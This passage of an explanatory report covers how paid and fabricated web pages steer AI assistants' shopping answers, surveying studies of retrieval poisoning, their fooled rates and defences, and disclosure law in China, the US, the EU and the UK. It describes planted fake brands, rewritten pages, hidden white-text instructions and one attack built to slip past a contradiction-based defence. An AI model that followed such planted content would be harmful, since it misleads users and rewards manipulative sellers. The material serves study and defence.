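An affiliate code identifies the account that receives the commission. Often a shop pays that commission through one programme covering everything it sells, so a code beside a Tarnfell boot doesn't show that Tarnfell had any contact with the reviewer. The reviewer might earn as much from the other boots on the page. The code does show that the reviewer has a reason to recommend buying something, and perhaps to favour the products that pay the highest commission.

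A disclosure is good evidence of payment because publishers usually have little to gain from claiming a payment they didn't receive. Software can read some disclosures. Since 2019, Google has asked website owners to add the label "sponsored" to the code of paid links. But the label applies only to links, and a paid article may not contain any. The law determines whether a publisher must disclose a payment, and many who should disclose don't.

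A checker should therefore record "no disclosure found" separately from "no commercial tie". *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) describes a program that marks missing evidence and checks whether an answer keeps its source's disclosures of such ties. The researchers have tested only that the program follows its own rules, and have not yet compared its judgments with people's.

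Test purchases are the most direct evidence an outsider can get without going to court. Tang and colleagues know that someone paid for only two of the placements in their study, the articles they ordered themselves. A purchase shows that an account accepts money, but the account may also repost ordinary news, and its owner may not reveal the other customers.

Researchers can trace the whole chain from payment to answer if they buy the posts themselves and invent the facts in them, as they did with the posts they ordered about PedoSAT. Such a test shows what a vendor can do for a client, but not whether a real company with an established reputation paid for its place in an answer.

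Legal discovery can reveal who paid for an article. In some legal systems, including that of the United States, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and often from outsiders such as an agency or a bank. An invoice that lists the article, together with the client's instructions, would establish who paid and what they asked for. But someone first has to find a defendant and grounds to sue, and the vendor may be in a country where the court has no power. Because the process can take years, it can't help an assistant decide which pages to trust while a user waits, though it can later punish a campaign or confirm a detector's findings.

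Even proof of payment may not show that the brand knew what it was buying. Tarnfell might hire a marketing agency to make its boots more visible in AI answers. The agency could pass the work to a GEO vendor, which pays the owners of 50 accounts to post reviews. Tarnfell's invoice might list only "content distribution", and the account owners may know Tarnfell's name only from the reviews they post. Each party sees only the contract it signed, and nobody has to tell Tarnfell that the reviewers are invented.

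The payer could also be someone else, such as a retailer with unsold boots or a rival hoping to get Tarnfell penalised. Tang and colleagues gave clients and accounts pseudonyms, and they do not claim that any of them broke the law. An assistant's provider could be similarly careful. It can treat 50 coordinated pages as one source based on how the accounts behave, but it would need a contract or a payment record before telling users that Tarnfell had paid for the pages.

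## Limiting influence when sources are ranked and combined

A provider that can't prove who paid for a page can still limit how much the page changes an answer. It can move the page down the list the model reads or count several copies of it as one source. Both measures also affect honest pages.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) used a benchmark called FORGE to test four such measures against a fake brand. For each of 225 real products, they wrote a shopping question in Chinese and saved ten pages from a live web search. On the first three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and left the rest, including the web address, unchanged. They then gave the ten pages to 12 models and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the invented brand's name.

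The fooled rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small open model, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 47.6%. The invented brand ranked first in 57% of the fooled answers. In 275 tests with unaltered pages, no model named an invented brand. Newer versions of the commercial models have come out since these tests.

Luo and Chen also varied the number of altered pages for six open models, using only questions about digital products and home appliances.

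| Altered pages out of ten | Fooled rate, least affected model | Fooled rate, most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first result) | 2% | 27% |
| 3 | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 100% |

A single altered page had much less effect lower in the list, where the average fooled rate was 4% or less. But the first position is not especially hard to reach, since in 52.4% of the searches the first result came from a platform for user-generated content.

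Models were harder to fool about products when they already had information about the brands. The average fooled rate was 22.8% for phones and computers, compared with 81.7% for restaurants. Luo and Chen also asked the six open models to name brands without reading any pages. Categories in which the models' lists agreed more tended to have lower fooled rates.

A preference for known brands lowers the fooled rate but also puts honest new brands at a disadvantage. The benchmark includes no honest new brands, so it can't measure how large that disadvantage is.

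### Four defences against a fake brand

The table shows how the four defences performed. The two filters remove brands from the finished answer, and the table gives their drawback as the share of real brands they also removed.

| Defence | Effect on fake brands | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be sceptical | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points | Not measured |
| Keep only brands the model also names without reading pages | Removed 95% | 62% to 79%, depending on the model |
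| Keep only brands that appear on at least four of the ten pages | Removed 90% | 52% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Put pages from more tightly controlled sites first | Removed 17% | None |

The scepticism prompt told models to give less weight to unfamiliar brands that lacked support from several independent sources. It made little difference to the open models, but the commercial models did 24 points worse on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro worsened from 40% to 84%. Luo and Chen think the prompt makes a model consider a brand it would otherwise have overlooked. The altered pages also appear to meet the prompt's condition, since three of them support the same brand.

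Part of the increase may come from the counting method, which counts an answer as fooled even if it names the invented brand only to warn against it. Such warnings were rare in the main test, where 99% of the fooled answers recommended the brand, but a prompt that asks for scepticism could easily produce more of them.

A cautious prompt did help in *SafeGEO*, the study of misleading seller pages. Wen and colleagues told models to require clear support for important claims and to preserve any uncertainty when sources disagreed. This reduced how often the unsuitable product ranked in the top three, by 15.1 percentage points for Gemma, 11.0 for Qwen and 2.8 for Devstral. The other sources in *SafeGEO* were truthful and could contradict the seller. In FORGE, the seven unaltered pages don't mention the invented brand, so a careful model finds no disagreement.

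Asking a model for more explanation does not reliably limit influence. When Wen and colleagues required a reason and citations for each top recommendation, Qwen's rate of recommending the unsuitable product rose by 7.5 points. In FORGE, one small model was fooled 56.9% of the time with step-by-step reasoning on and 38.7% with it off. Yet when models identified and rejected the fake brand, their reasoning was typically about six times as long as when they recommended it. A little reasoning may only help a model justify what it has read.

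The filter that relies on the model's own knowledge would exclude almost any new company but accept a brand that had been successfully planted in the training data.

The four-page rule works in FORGE because the fake brand is on exactly three pages. With a threshold of three, the filter caught only 2% of the fakes and removed 49% of the real brands, because reviewers often recommend different products. The loss of real brands would probably be smaller in ordinary use, since the experiment erased real brands from three pages. A threshold of five removed 74% of the real brands and hardly any more fakes than a threshold of four.

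For the last defence, Luo and Chen sorted websites by how easily a seller can publish there. Pages from staffed publications and official brand sites came first, shops next and user-generated content last. Across the six open models, the fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. The new order fixed 219 answers but spoiled 106 others, mostly because some of the altered pages were on sites that moved up.

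Because of that side effect, a paid article in a magazine would rise along with the magazine's honest reviews, which gives advertisers another reason to buy such articles. The sorting also relied on a hand-made list of 63 web domains and treated every unlisted site as a shop. A small workshop's website would almost certainly be treated that way, while a famous boot maker's could make the top group.

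### Training a reranker to demote rewritten pages

A reranker can also learn which pages to move down. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes GEO Defender, a system that does this in its first stage and in its second gives the answering model written advice about which of the remaining pages to use.

In one study, an attacker rewrites one of ten pages to attract citations but keeps its facts. A perplexity filter flagged only 15 of the 616 rewritten pages, along with 252 pages that had not been rewritten.

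The first stage starts with an ordinary reranker whose scores can be converted into probabilities that add up to 1 across the candidate pages. Li and colleagues leave this model's weights alone and train a small add-on to adjust its scores. For each page, they measure the adjustment as:

change = ln(probability with the add-on ÷ probability without it)

A positive change means the add-on has promoted the page. Training uses pairs in which one page should gain on the other, and it tries to make this loss small:

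loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (change for the preferred page − change for the rewritten page))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5. Suppose the add-on raises the original page from 20% to 30% and lowers the rewritten version from 30% to 15%. On a log scale, the changes are ln 1.5 and ln 0.5, which differ by about 1.1, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640. The loss depends on the shift relative to the old reranker, so it can fall even while the rewritten page still ranks first.

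In half of the pairs, the preferred page is the original version of the rewritten one. In the others, it is a different relevant page, which discourages the add-on from just learning the quirks of particular rewrites. A further term penalises the add-on for changing the two honest pages by different amounts:

penalty = (change for the original page − change for the other honest page)²

This helps preserve how the old reranker ranked honest pages by relevance. The training set had only 36 examples, drawn from 12 questions.

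In the second stage, another model compares successful answers with answers that used the rewritten page or neglected honest pages. From these comparisons it writes and revises a list of rules, each describing warning signs, signs that a page is honest, and when the rule applies. The final list goes into the prompt of the answering model, which can use a page normally, keep it as a fallback or ignore it.

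Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, GEO Defender reduced the share of attacks in which the answer cited the rewritten page from 50.32% to 6.20%. Citations of honest pages were at 94.12% of their number in answers to the same questions with no rewritten page, compared with 87.80% without the defence. These percentages are based on total citations, so they would not change if one honest page lost citations to another.

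The stages do different jobs, as the results for GPT-5.5 show.

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of honest pages, relative to unattacked answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker alone stops most of the attacks and keeps nearly all the honest citations. Adding the written advice halves the remaining attacks, but it also makes the model less likely to use honest pages. A provider worried about small sellers might reasonably use only the reranker.

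### What happens to an honest editor

Suppose a workshop that makes good boots runs its web page through one of the same rewriting tools. The page would probably lose its place in the ranking, because the reranker is trained to prefer the original to the rewrite even though the facts are the same. Like a text detector, the reranker can't tell the workshop from an attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimization and manipulation differ "in intent rather than mechanism".

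The 94.12% figure doesn't address this, because nobody had rewritten the honest pages for the test. A fairer test would measure how often assistants still cite honest sellers' pages that have been rewritten with the same tools.

GEO Defender also does more than cancel the advantage of rewriting; it seems to penalise pages for having been edited. Before the defence, the rewritten pages reached the reranker's top five in 345 of 616 cases (56%), compared with the 50% expected for an average page among ten candidates. Rewriting therefore seems to have given these pages only a modest advantage at this stage, yet with the defence, answers cited them just 6.20% of the time. On the live web, the edited page has replaced the original, so demoting it can hide useful facts that appear nowhere else.

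Li and colleagues tested the defence on four rewriting methods not used in training, and it still worked well, though less consistently. None of these methods had been designed to evade the defence. Because the code is public, a seller could tune a page against a similar reranker, as they could against the SCI-Defense judge. The 6.20% figure doesn't account for such tuning.

### Answering from each page separately

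If a model reads ten pages together, one of them can affect how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which avoids this. The model answers the question separately from each page or small group of pages, and a fixed procedure combines the answers.

A vote in which each page can support only one brand limits the influence of a paid page. Pages with no relevant information produce "I don't know" and don't vote. Suppose the honest pages give the boot brand Brackwell four more votes than Tarnfell. Three paid pages can't overturn that lead, whatever they contain, but four can force a tie.

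Votes in free text are harder to count, because "Brackwell" and "I'd buy the Brackwell" are the same vote in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and writes the final answer from the common ones. Another version adds up the probabilities that separate runs give to each next word. Each run can add at most 1 to a word's total, so one bad page has limited influence.

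RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events when there was no attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. RobustRAG lowered the success rate of two known kinds of attack from over 90% to about 10%.

The proof assumes a limit on the number of malicious pages, usually one in ten in the tests. Useful honest pages must also outnumber malicious ones. Computing the guarantee requires knowing which pages are honest and what the correct answer is, so the guarantee describes performance on a test set. A provider that doesn't know which pages are paid for can't calculate it for a new question.

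These assumptions fit shopping questions badly. Honest reviewers disagree about which boots are best, so the leading brand may be only one or two votes ahead. Reading pages separately can also stop the model from noticing that a pricing page contradicts the seller's page. Comparing pages in this way made claim checking the most effective defence in *SafeGEO*. It reduced the share of Gemma's answers whose first choice broke a firm requirement from 75.6% to 46.6%.

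*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gets an answer from each page, uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers, and selects the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The answering model then reads the selected pages together.

When the first of ten pages contained a malicious instruction, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on current-events questions was 49% without the defence and 70% with it. With no attack, accuracy was 77% without the defence and 76% with it. The theoretical guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and the second model can usually detect when they contradict honest ones.

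Shen and colleagues tested one attack designed for their defence. If the correct answer was A and the attacker wanted B, the malicious page made the model answer "A or B", which rarely counts as a contradiction of A. When this page ranked first, it got into the selected set 72.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the answering model usually still chose A.

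An attack with that result fails on a factual question, but it can succeed when a user asks which product to buy. A page saying that Brackwell makes fine boots and Tarnfell's are just as good doesn't contradict other sources, and it may add Tarnfell to a list of recommendations.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

These studies differ in what the attacker can do and what counts as success. The table uses the most effective defence in *SafeGEO* and page reordering for FORGE.

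| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Success rate before and after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Chen | The brand named on three of ten pages | The fake brand appears in the answer | 50.4% → 42.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | The claims on one seller's page | An unsuitable product reaches Gemma's top three | 79.6% → 49.9% |
| Li and colleagues | The wording of one of ten pages | The answer cites the page | 50.3% → 6.2% |
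| Xiang and colleagues | Everything on a small number of pages | The attacker's wrong answer appears | Over 90% → about 10% |

The fake-brand pages in FORGE keep their original wording apart from the brand name, so a reranker that has learned to detect rewriting may miss them. GEO Defender's 6.2% is therefore no reason to expect it to stop them. Because a citation can have little effect on an answer, Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 score each rewritten page's influence from 0 to 100. The average fell from 36.0 to 3.9, which is better evidence than the citations alone.

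None of these defences has been shown to work against a vendor that publishes freely on the live web. Such a vendor can keep adding pages, while most of the tests allow only one or a few. Whether a defence still works as pages are added depends on whether it counts pages or independent sources.

### Four pages from one vendor

A rule might require a brand to appear on at least four of ten pages. Tarnfell meets it because a vendor published four copies of an article about it, and all four appear in the search results. Brackwell also meets it with four pages, although two of them reprint the same review. A small workshop with two independent reviews does not.

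| Brand | Pages | Independent sources | Needs four pages | Needs four sources | Needs two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnfell | 4 | 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Brackwell | 4 | 3 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Workshop | 2 | 2 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Grouping the copies stops Tarnfell, but keeping the threshold at four also removes Brackwell. A lower threshold is fairer to both honest brands but makes every grouping mistake more harmful.

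In Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a program that compares overlapping runs of words recognised 92% of lightly edited news reprints. Suppose it has the same chance of recognising each of Tarnfell's three extra copies, independently of the others. Tarnfell passes the two-source rule if the program misses at least one:

1 − 0.92³ ≈ 22%

A vendor with three extra copies passes the four-source rule only if all three go undetected, which happens about once in 2,000 attempts (0.08³). With ten extra copies, the chance of passing the two-source rule rises to 57%, so a vendor can beat a low threshold by buying more copies.

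Rewording an article takes even less effort, and the program recognised none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore compared the names, dates and figures in the two texts. Their test treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details were new. It caught 91% of the rewritten articles and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised just 17% of pairs in which journalists had written their own articles from the same source.

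These were news stories, and product reviews might cause more false alarms. Two honest reviewers of a Tarnfell boot will both give its name, price and weight, and a short review may contain few other details. A provider would need to test the method on reviews before using it to merge them.

Some sources are neither copies nor fully independent. Four reviewers might each write their own opinion of a boot that Tarnfell gave them for free. If ρ measures how strongly their errors tend to go together, from 0 to 1, a standard statistical correction gives:

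effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four reviewers with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 count as 1.6 independent sources, but nobody knows ρ for sources on the open web. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares full counting, removing duplicates and discounting for overlap in cases where the correct answer can be calculated exactly.

Another approach is to group pages by where their evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a language model to do this. Reposts and paraphrases of one press release count as one source, while separate interviews or measurements count separately. This is closer to what a shopper needs, but a vendor can invent measurements that would count as separate sources. Pages whose publishers coordinate without copying each other remain an unsolved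 problem, according to Metales and colleagues. Shared accounts and synchronized posting can help identify these pages, if the provider has the records.

### Showing the model one copy

Metales and colleagues also tested whether copies of a report make models more likely to accept its claims, using false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

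They then inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. When phi4 saw every report, it accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With one report per group, it accepted 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, improved by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 percentage points.

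Removing copies is a much better tradeoff than the four-page rule in FORGE, probably because it leaves the decision to the model. A product with one good review can still be chosen. The method helps little when a model accepts a claim from a single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for 93% of the false claims about invented people.

### Labels, uncertainty and alternatives

A provider can also label copies instead of removing them. Metales and colleagues added a note saying that three reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims, down from 76%, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim rather than as information about the number of sources. The note made no clear difference for phi4.

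The provider also has to assign the label, because a vendor would otherwise label its own page "independent test". *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source can change how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim.

Letting a model answer that it is unsure helps less when the same report is repeated. phi4 gave that answer for 68% of the false claims after one report but only 4% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 89% to 41%. A provider that wants the model's stated uncertainty to be reliable should therefore remove copies before asking how sure it is.

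A fixed rule for declining to answer can also block true claims. In one of Metales and colleagues' simulations, half of the true claims had only one source, so requiring two sources blocked them. Claims about small firms' products may often have only one source. A seller could also exploit a rule against answering when the evidence is close by buying just enough pages to create a tie, which would stop the assistant from recommending the rival that had been ahead.

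These experiments tested how labels affect models, but not whether a shopper who saw "four of these pages share one publisher" would choose a different boot, so the value of such labels to users is still unknown.

Showing alternatives is more useful when honest sources disagree. Shen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could look for several large groups of consistent pages, then describe each view or ask the user a clarifying question. They haven't tested this. For boots, one group might favour light models and another durable ones, so the assistant could ask which the user prefers. But it would have to group the copies first, or the answer could present Tarnfell's four pages as a view shared by several independent sources.

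## Disclosure law and platform rules

Assistants that have to guess which pages someone paid for will sometimes guess wrong, and they would have to guess less often if publishers labelled their paid articles. China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have laws that require some form of label, but most of these laws assume a person reads the page. When an assistant reads it instead, it is less clear who has to tell the user about the payment: the brand, the agency it hired, the publisher, the site that hosts the article or the assistant's provider.

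### When the first reader is a machine

The main test in consumer law is whether a practice is likely to mislead people. A paid article on a public website can meet that test even if no assistant is involved, because people can read the article directly. A publisher probably couldn't defend itself by arguing that most of its visitors were crawlers.

Text that only machines read is a harder case. An instruction in white letters on a white page doesn't deceive human visitors, so any deception happens later, when an assistant repeats the recommendation to a user. Someone may have to prove that the assistant repeated it.

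Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, write that under Chinese law, if a company invents a ranking or score, the authorities don't necessarily have to prove that an AI cited it or that a customer believed it. It also matters little whether the assistant recommends the company every time, though this can affect the size of the penalty. But if the authorities accuse a vendor of disrupting the assistant itself, they need evidence of how the interference worked and what effect it had, and a single answer isn't enough. Chen and Zhu suggest combining repeated tests over time with unusual citation records and the vendor's publishing logs.

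### China's campaign and its first fines

China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise an advertisement as one. Publishers of advertisements that break this rule can face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000. Internet advertising rules from 2023 also require the word "advertisement" on product reviews and shared experiences that promote something and include a way to buy it. The 2023 requirement does not cover a paid article without a shopping link, so officials have to decide whether the article counts as an advertisement under the Advertising Law.

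The market regulator issued a guide to enforcing this requirement in August 2024. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, by the newsletter writer datayuan, says the guide requires a label on AI-generated advertisements. Such a rule would cover an advertisement that a model wrote for a seller, but it might not cover an assistant's summary of someone else's article, since the provider may not know that anyone paid for the article.

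On 30 April 2026, six weeks after the broadcast about the invented wristband, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. Its notice, translated as *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, lists malicious marketing with GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning", alongside tampering with training data and forging authoritative data. It also targets people who sell tutorials and tools for the purpose. The shorter official English report, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), doesn't mention GEO.

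The same item criticises AI services that don't cross-check their sources, warn users of risks or link to the pages they cite. The campaign therefore covers the assistant's provider as well as the people who publish the content. The notice doesn't define "malicious", so it's unclear whether an accurate paid article would count.

"Data poisoning" is also a loose name for most GEO, which works through pages the assistant retrieves and needs no access to training data. The Ministry of State Security emphasized the training route in a warning published in 环球网's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, which describes small amounts of false content becoming a model's standard answer. The experiments on planted company preferences support that claim only weakly, and the evidence for influence through search is much stronger.

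According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), China ran an AI cleanup campaign for the second year running, and its new targets included data poisoning. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same campaign removed or penalised over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These totals cover everything from impersonation to violent material, with no separate figure for GEO.

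Local market regulators have fined at least two GEO vendors. In June 2026, a Beijing district regulator fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to 杨 (2026), *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*. Inspectors found that six award plaques on the company's office wall had cost it 2,400 yuan and came from bodies with no legal registration. Baifu had also published an article giving itself a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these figures from competitors' publicity, then paid media brokers to spread them to rank higher in AI search. It listed 20 success stories but couldn't supply evidence for its clients' AI rankings.

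A small vendor in Shenzhen received the second fine, also 50,000 yuan. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that the vendor used its own software to test which kinds of content AI models are more likely to use, then made up industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false publicity under unfair competition law.

Both vendors were fined for making things up, not for leaving a label off an accurate article, and neither case penalised an AI provider. The fines were modest compared with what vendors charge, but large by the standards of Chinese advertising enforcement. The most expensive Chinese vendor in the survey by Liu and colleagues charged from $1,130 a month, so a single client on that plan would cover the fine in a little over six months. 新华网's *市场监管总局公布7起涉导向违法广告典型案例* (2026) reports 33,754 advertising cases in the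 first nine months of 2026 and 165 million yuan in fines and confiscations, an average of about 4,900 yuan per case.

Lawyers expect more scrutiny of GEO. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Regulating AI Marketing In China* (2026) says the same television programme attacked targeted advertising a decade ago, and about three years of intense scrutiny followed. For now, it says, most authorities and commentators think existing laws on advertising, competition and consumer rights cover manipulative GEO.

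Those laws are least certain when the content is true. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi imagine a company that pays a vendor to publish many pieces across several platforms. No single piece is clearly false, but together they repeat selected strengths of the company until assistants reach a one-sided conclusion. Chen and Zhu think the authorities would have to judge whether the campaign as a whole misleads, and they don't offer a fixed test. Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes four criteria: truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A separate transparency criterion helps here because an accurate article can be truthful without being transparent.

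The industry has also begun to write its own rules. Pentzek (2026), in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, describes voluntary Chinese standards on visibility metrics, vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. Vendors that invent their own awards seem unlikely to adopt these standards.

### United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, including omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies this to paid endorsements. If a brand has a connection with an endorser that readers wouldn't expect, and knowing about it would change how much they trusted the endorsement, someone has to disclose it clearly, even if every claim in the endorsement is true. Under the Guides, brands, endorsers and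 intermediaries such as public relations firms may all be liable. The Guides are the agency's interpretation of the law and don't bind anyone by themselves.

The FTC has acted against undisclosed paid articles in magazines. In 2016, it settled with the department store Lord & Taylor, which had paid for and approved an article in the online magazine *Nylon* that didn't mention the payment. In 2018, it settled with a public relations firm, Creaxion, and the publisher of a gymnastics magazine over mosquito repellent promotions that ran as ordinary features. Both cases concerned articles aimed at human readers.

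The FTC may have come closest to the problem of AI summaries in its 2015 guide to native advertising, which is advertising that resembles the content around it. The guide tells advertisers to make sure their disclosures remain when other people republish an article, including when a link to it appears in unpaid search results, and suggests putting a disclosure at the start of the link. An assistant would be more likely to detect the payment if a brand followed this advice than if it put a small logo in the margin. But the guide addresses advertisers, and it doesn't tell an assistant's provider to make the assistant repeat the disclosure.

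A separate rule on reviews took effect in October 2024, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. It bars businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, and from presenting review sites they control as independent. Reviews attributed to invented boot owners would clearly break this rule. A paid article by a real magazine writer isn't a customer review, so a case against it would have to rest on Section 5.

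The agency has recently been reluctant to pursue the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate detailed fake customer reviews from very little input, but it set aside its own order in December 2025. It would be even less likely to pursue a provider whose assistant repeated an article that the provider didn't know was paid for.

### European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists some practices as illegal in all circumstances. One is promoting a product through editorial content that a trader has paid for, without making the payment clear to consumers. The authorities don't have to show that the content changed anyone's mind. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that payment can take forms other than money, such as free use of photographs. A free pair of boots could therefore count as payment if a brand gave them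 to a reviewer in return for coverage.

The duty falls on the brand and on anyone acting for it, which would include its agency. But in 2013, the same court held that the directive's ban didn't apply to a newspaper publisher whose articles promoted other companies' products, which left national law free to regulate such publishers. German press laws, for instance, require publishers to mark paid articles with the word "Anzeige" (advertisement).

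Another blacklisted practice is providing search results without disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. An assistant that searches for boots at a user's request may well be providing search results in this sense. But the ban is aimed at payments that reach the company running the search, directly or indirectly. An ad-free provider takes no such payments, so Tarnfell's payment to a magazine would not trigger the ban.

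The Digital Services Act makes a similar distinction. Article 26 requires online platforms to label the advertisements they are paid to show. Platforms must also let users declare that their own posts are commercial, and label the posts they declare. A platform that provides a way to declare still meets the requirement to offer one, even if a vendor posts a paid review without declaring it.

The Act imposes additional duties on services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection and risks from deliberate manipulation of the service. This duty could in principle cover coordinated promotion aimed at an assistant's search function. It fits such a campaign better than any other EU provision because it doesn't require proof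 of who paid for a particular page. However, it leaves the service a lot of freedom to choose remedies.

The AI Act does little about paid influence. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI or with certain kinds of AI-generated content, but it does not require anyone to disclose a payment. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Steering someone to a second-best product would probably not meet that threshold.

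Many influencers do not follow disclosure rules. The Commission and national authorities checked 576 social media influencers for a February 2024 report and found that 97% posted commercial content, but only 20% consistently disclosed it. An assistant that treated every unlabelled post as independent would therefore often be wrong.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design and influencer marketing, among other things. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before it could bind anyone, so the act does not govern the answers assistants give today.

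### United Kingdom

The UK kept the EU's ban on unlabelled paid editorial content and added its own ban on fake reviews. Both are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to rule that a company has broken these bans and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

The review ban covers people who write or commission fake reviews, hide that a review was paid for, or offer such services. It also covers businesses that publish reviews without taking reasonable steps to keep fake ones out. The Act extends this duty to "consumer review information", which includes information derived from reviews. An assistant's statement that "customers find Tarnfell's boots very durable" might fit that definition. If so, the assistant's provider would owe the duty even if nobody had paid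 it. That reading is untested, and it would cover only summaries of customer reviews. A magazine article would fall under the other ban.

The CMA's agreements with Google and Amazon show what it considers reasonable. In 2025, under the law that preceded the Act, both companies promised to do more to detect fake reviews and penalise businesses that benefit from them. Google also agreed to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that had used fake reviews to improve their ratings. These warnings could be a model for assistants because they tell users about a business's conduct without requiring them to judge each review. They are fair only if Google has correctly identified who bought the reviews.

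### What search engines and platforms forbid

Private rules can be much broader than these laws, since a search engine doesn't need to prove deception before it lowers a page's ranking. On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of search spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out that the change only clarified that existing rules cover AI answers.

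One existing rule prohibits scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. Google tells website owners that the rule also applies to making pages for many variations of a query, if the main aim is to influence its AI answers. The position paper described below found that GEO vendors do something similar, generating many versions of a text to match the different ways users might phrase a question.

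But the rule depends on the publisher's purpose, which an outsider can't determine from the pages alone. A boot maker with separate pages for wet ground, wide feet and winter walking may be helping its customers, trying to appear in more answers, or both. A single paid article in a magazine is even harder to bring under the rule, because it isn't produced at scale.

Google has other policies that come closer. It may act against articles that companies pay for to gain links, though a paid article without links doesn't break this policy. It also penalises sites that publish outside content mainly to exploit their own good ranking, though Google and the EU are now in dispute over that policy. Microsoft's Bing guidelines forbid hiding instructions for its language models in a page. Each company's rules govern what appears in its own search products, so an assistant that gets its pages from another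 search engine benefits only if that engine enforces similar rules.

Some assistant providers now run their own search. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) reports that DeepSeek opened a search service to developers on 17 October 2026 and said it would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated text. The article notes that announcing a filter doesn't mean DeepSeek can recognise every case. Usage policies, such as Anthropic's ban on seeding AI sources with misleading material, apply when someone uses the provider's model to write the text. Neither kind of rule creates a label that other assistants could read.

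Platforms for user-generated content often require labels on paid content. YouTube asks creators to declare paid promotion and shows viewers a short notice on the video. Reddit has a tag for people who post on a brand's behalf. Wikipedia has the most demanding rule of the three. Paid editors must name their employer and their client, which is what someone tracing a payment needs to know.

These labels can disappear when an assistant reads the page. The notice on a YouTube video is part of the player, so a model that receives only the transcript doesn't get it. A platform could easily fix this by including the declaration in the text and data it supplies to search engines. That wouldn't help with accounts that never declare anything, such as those that published the $14 posts about PedoSAT.

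### A proposal for labels on answers

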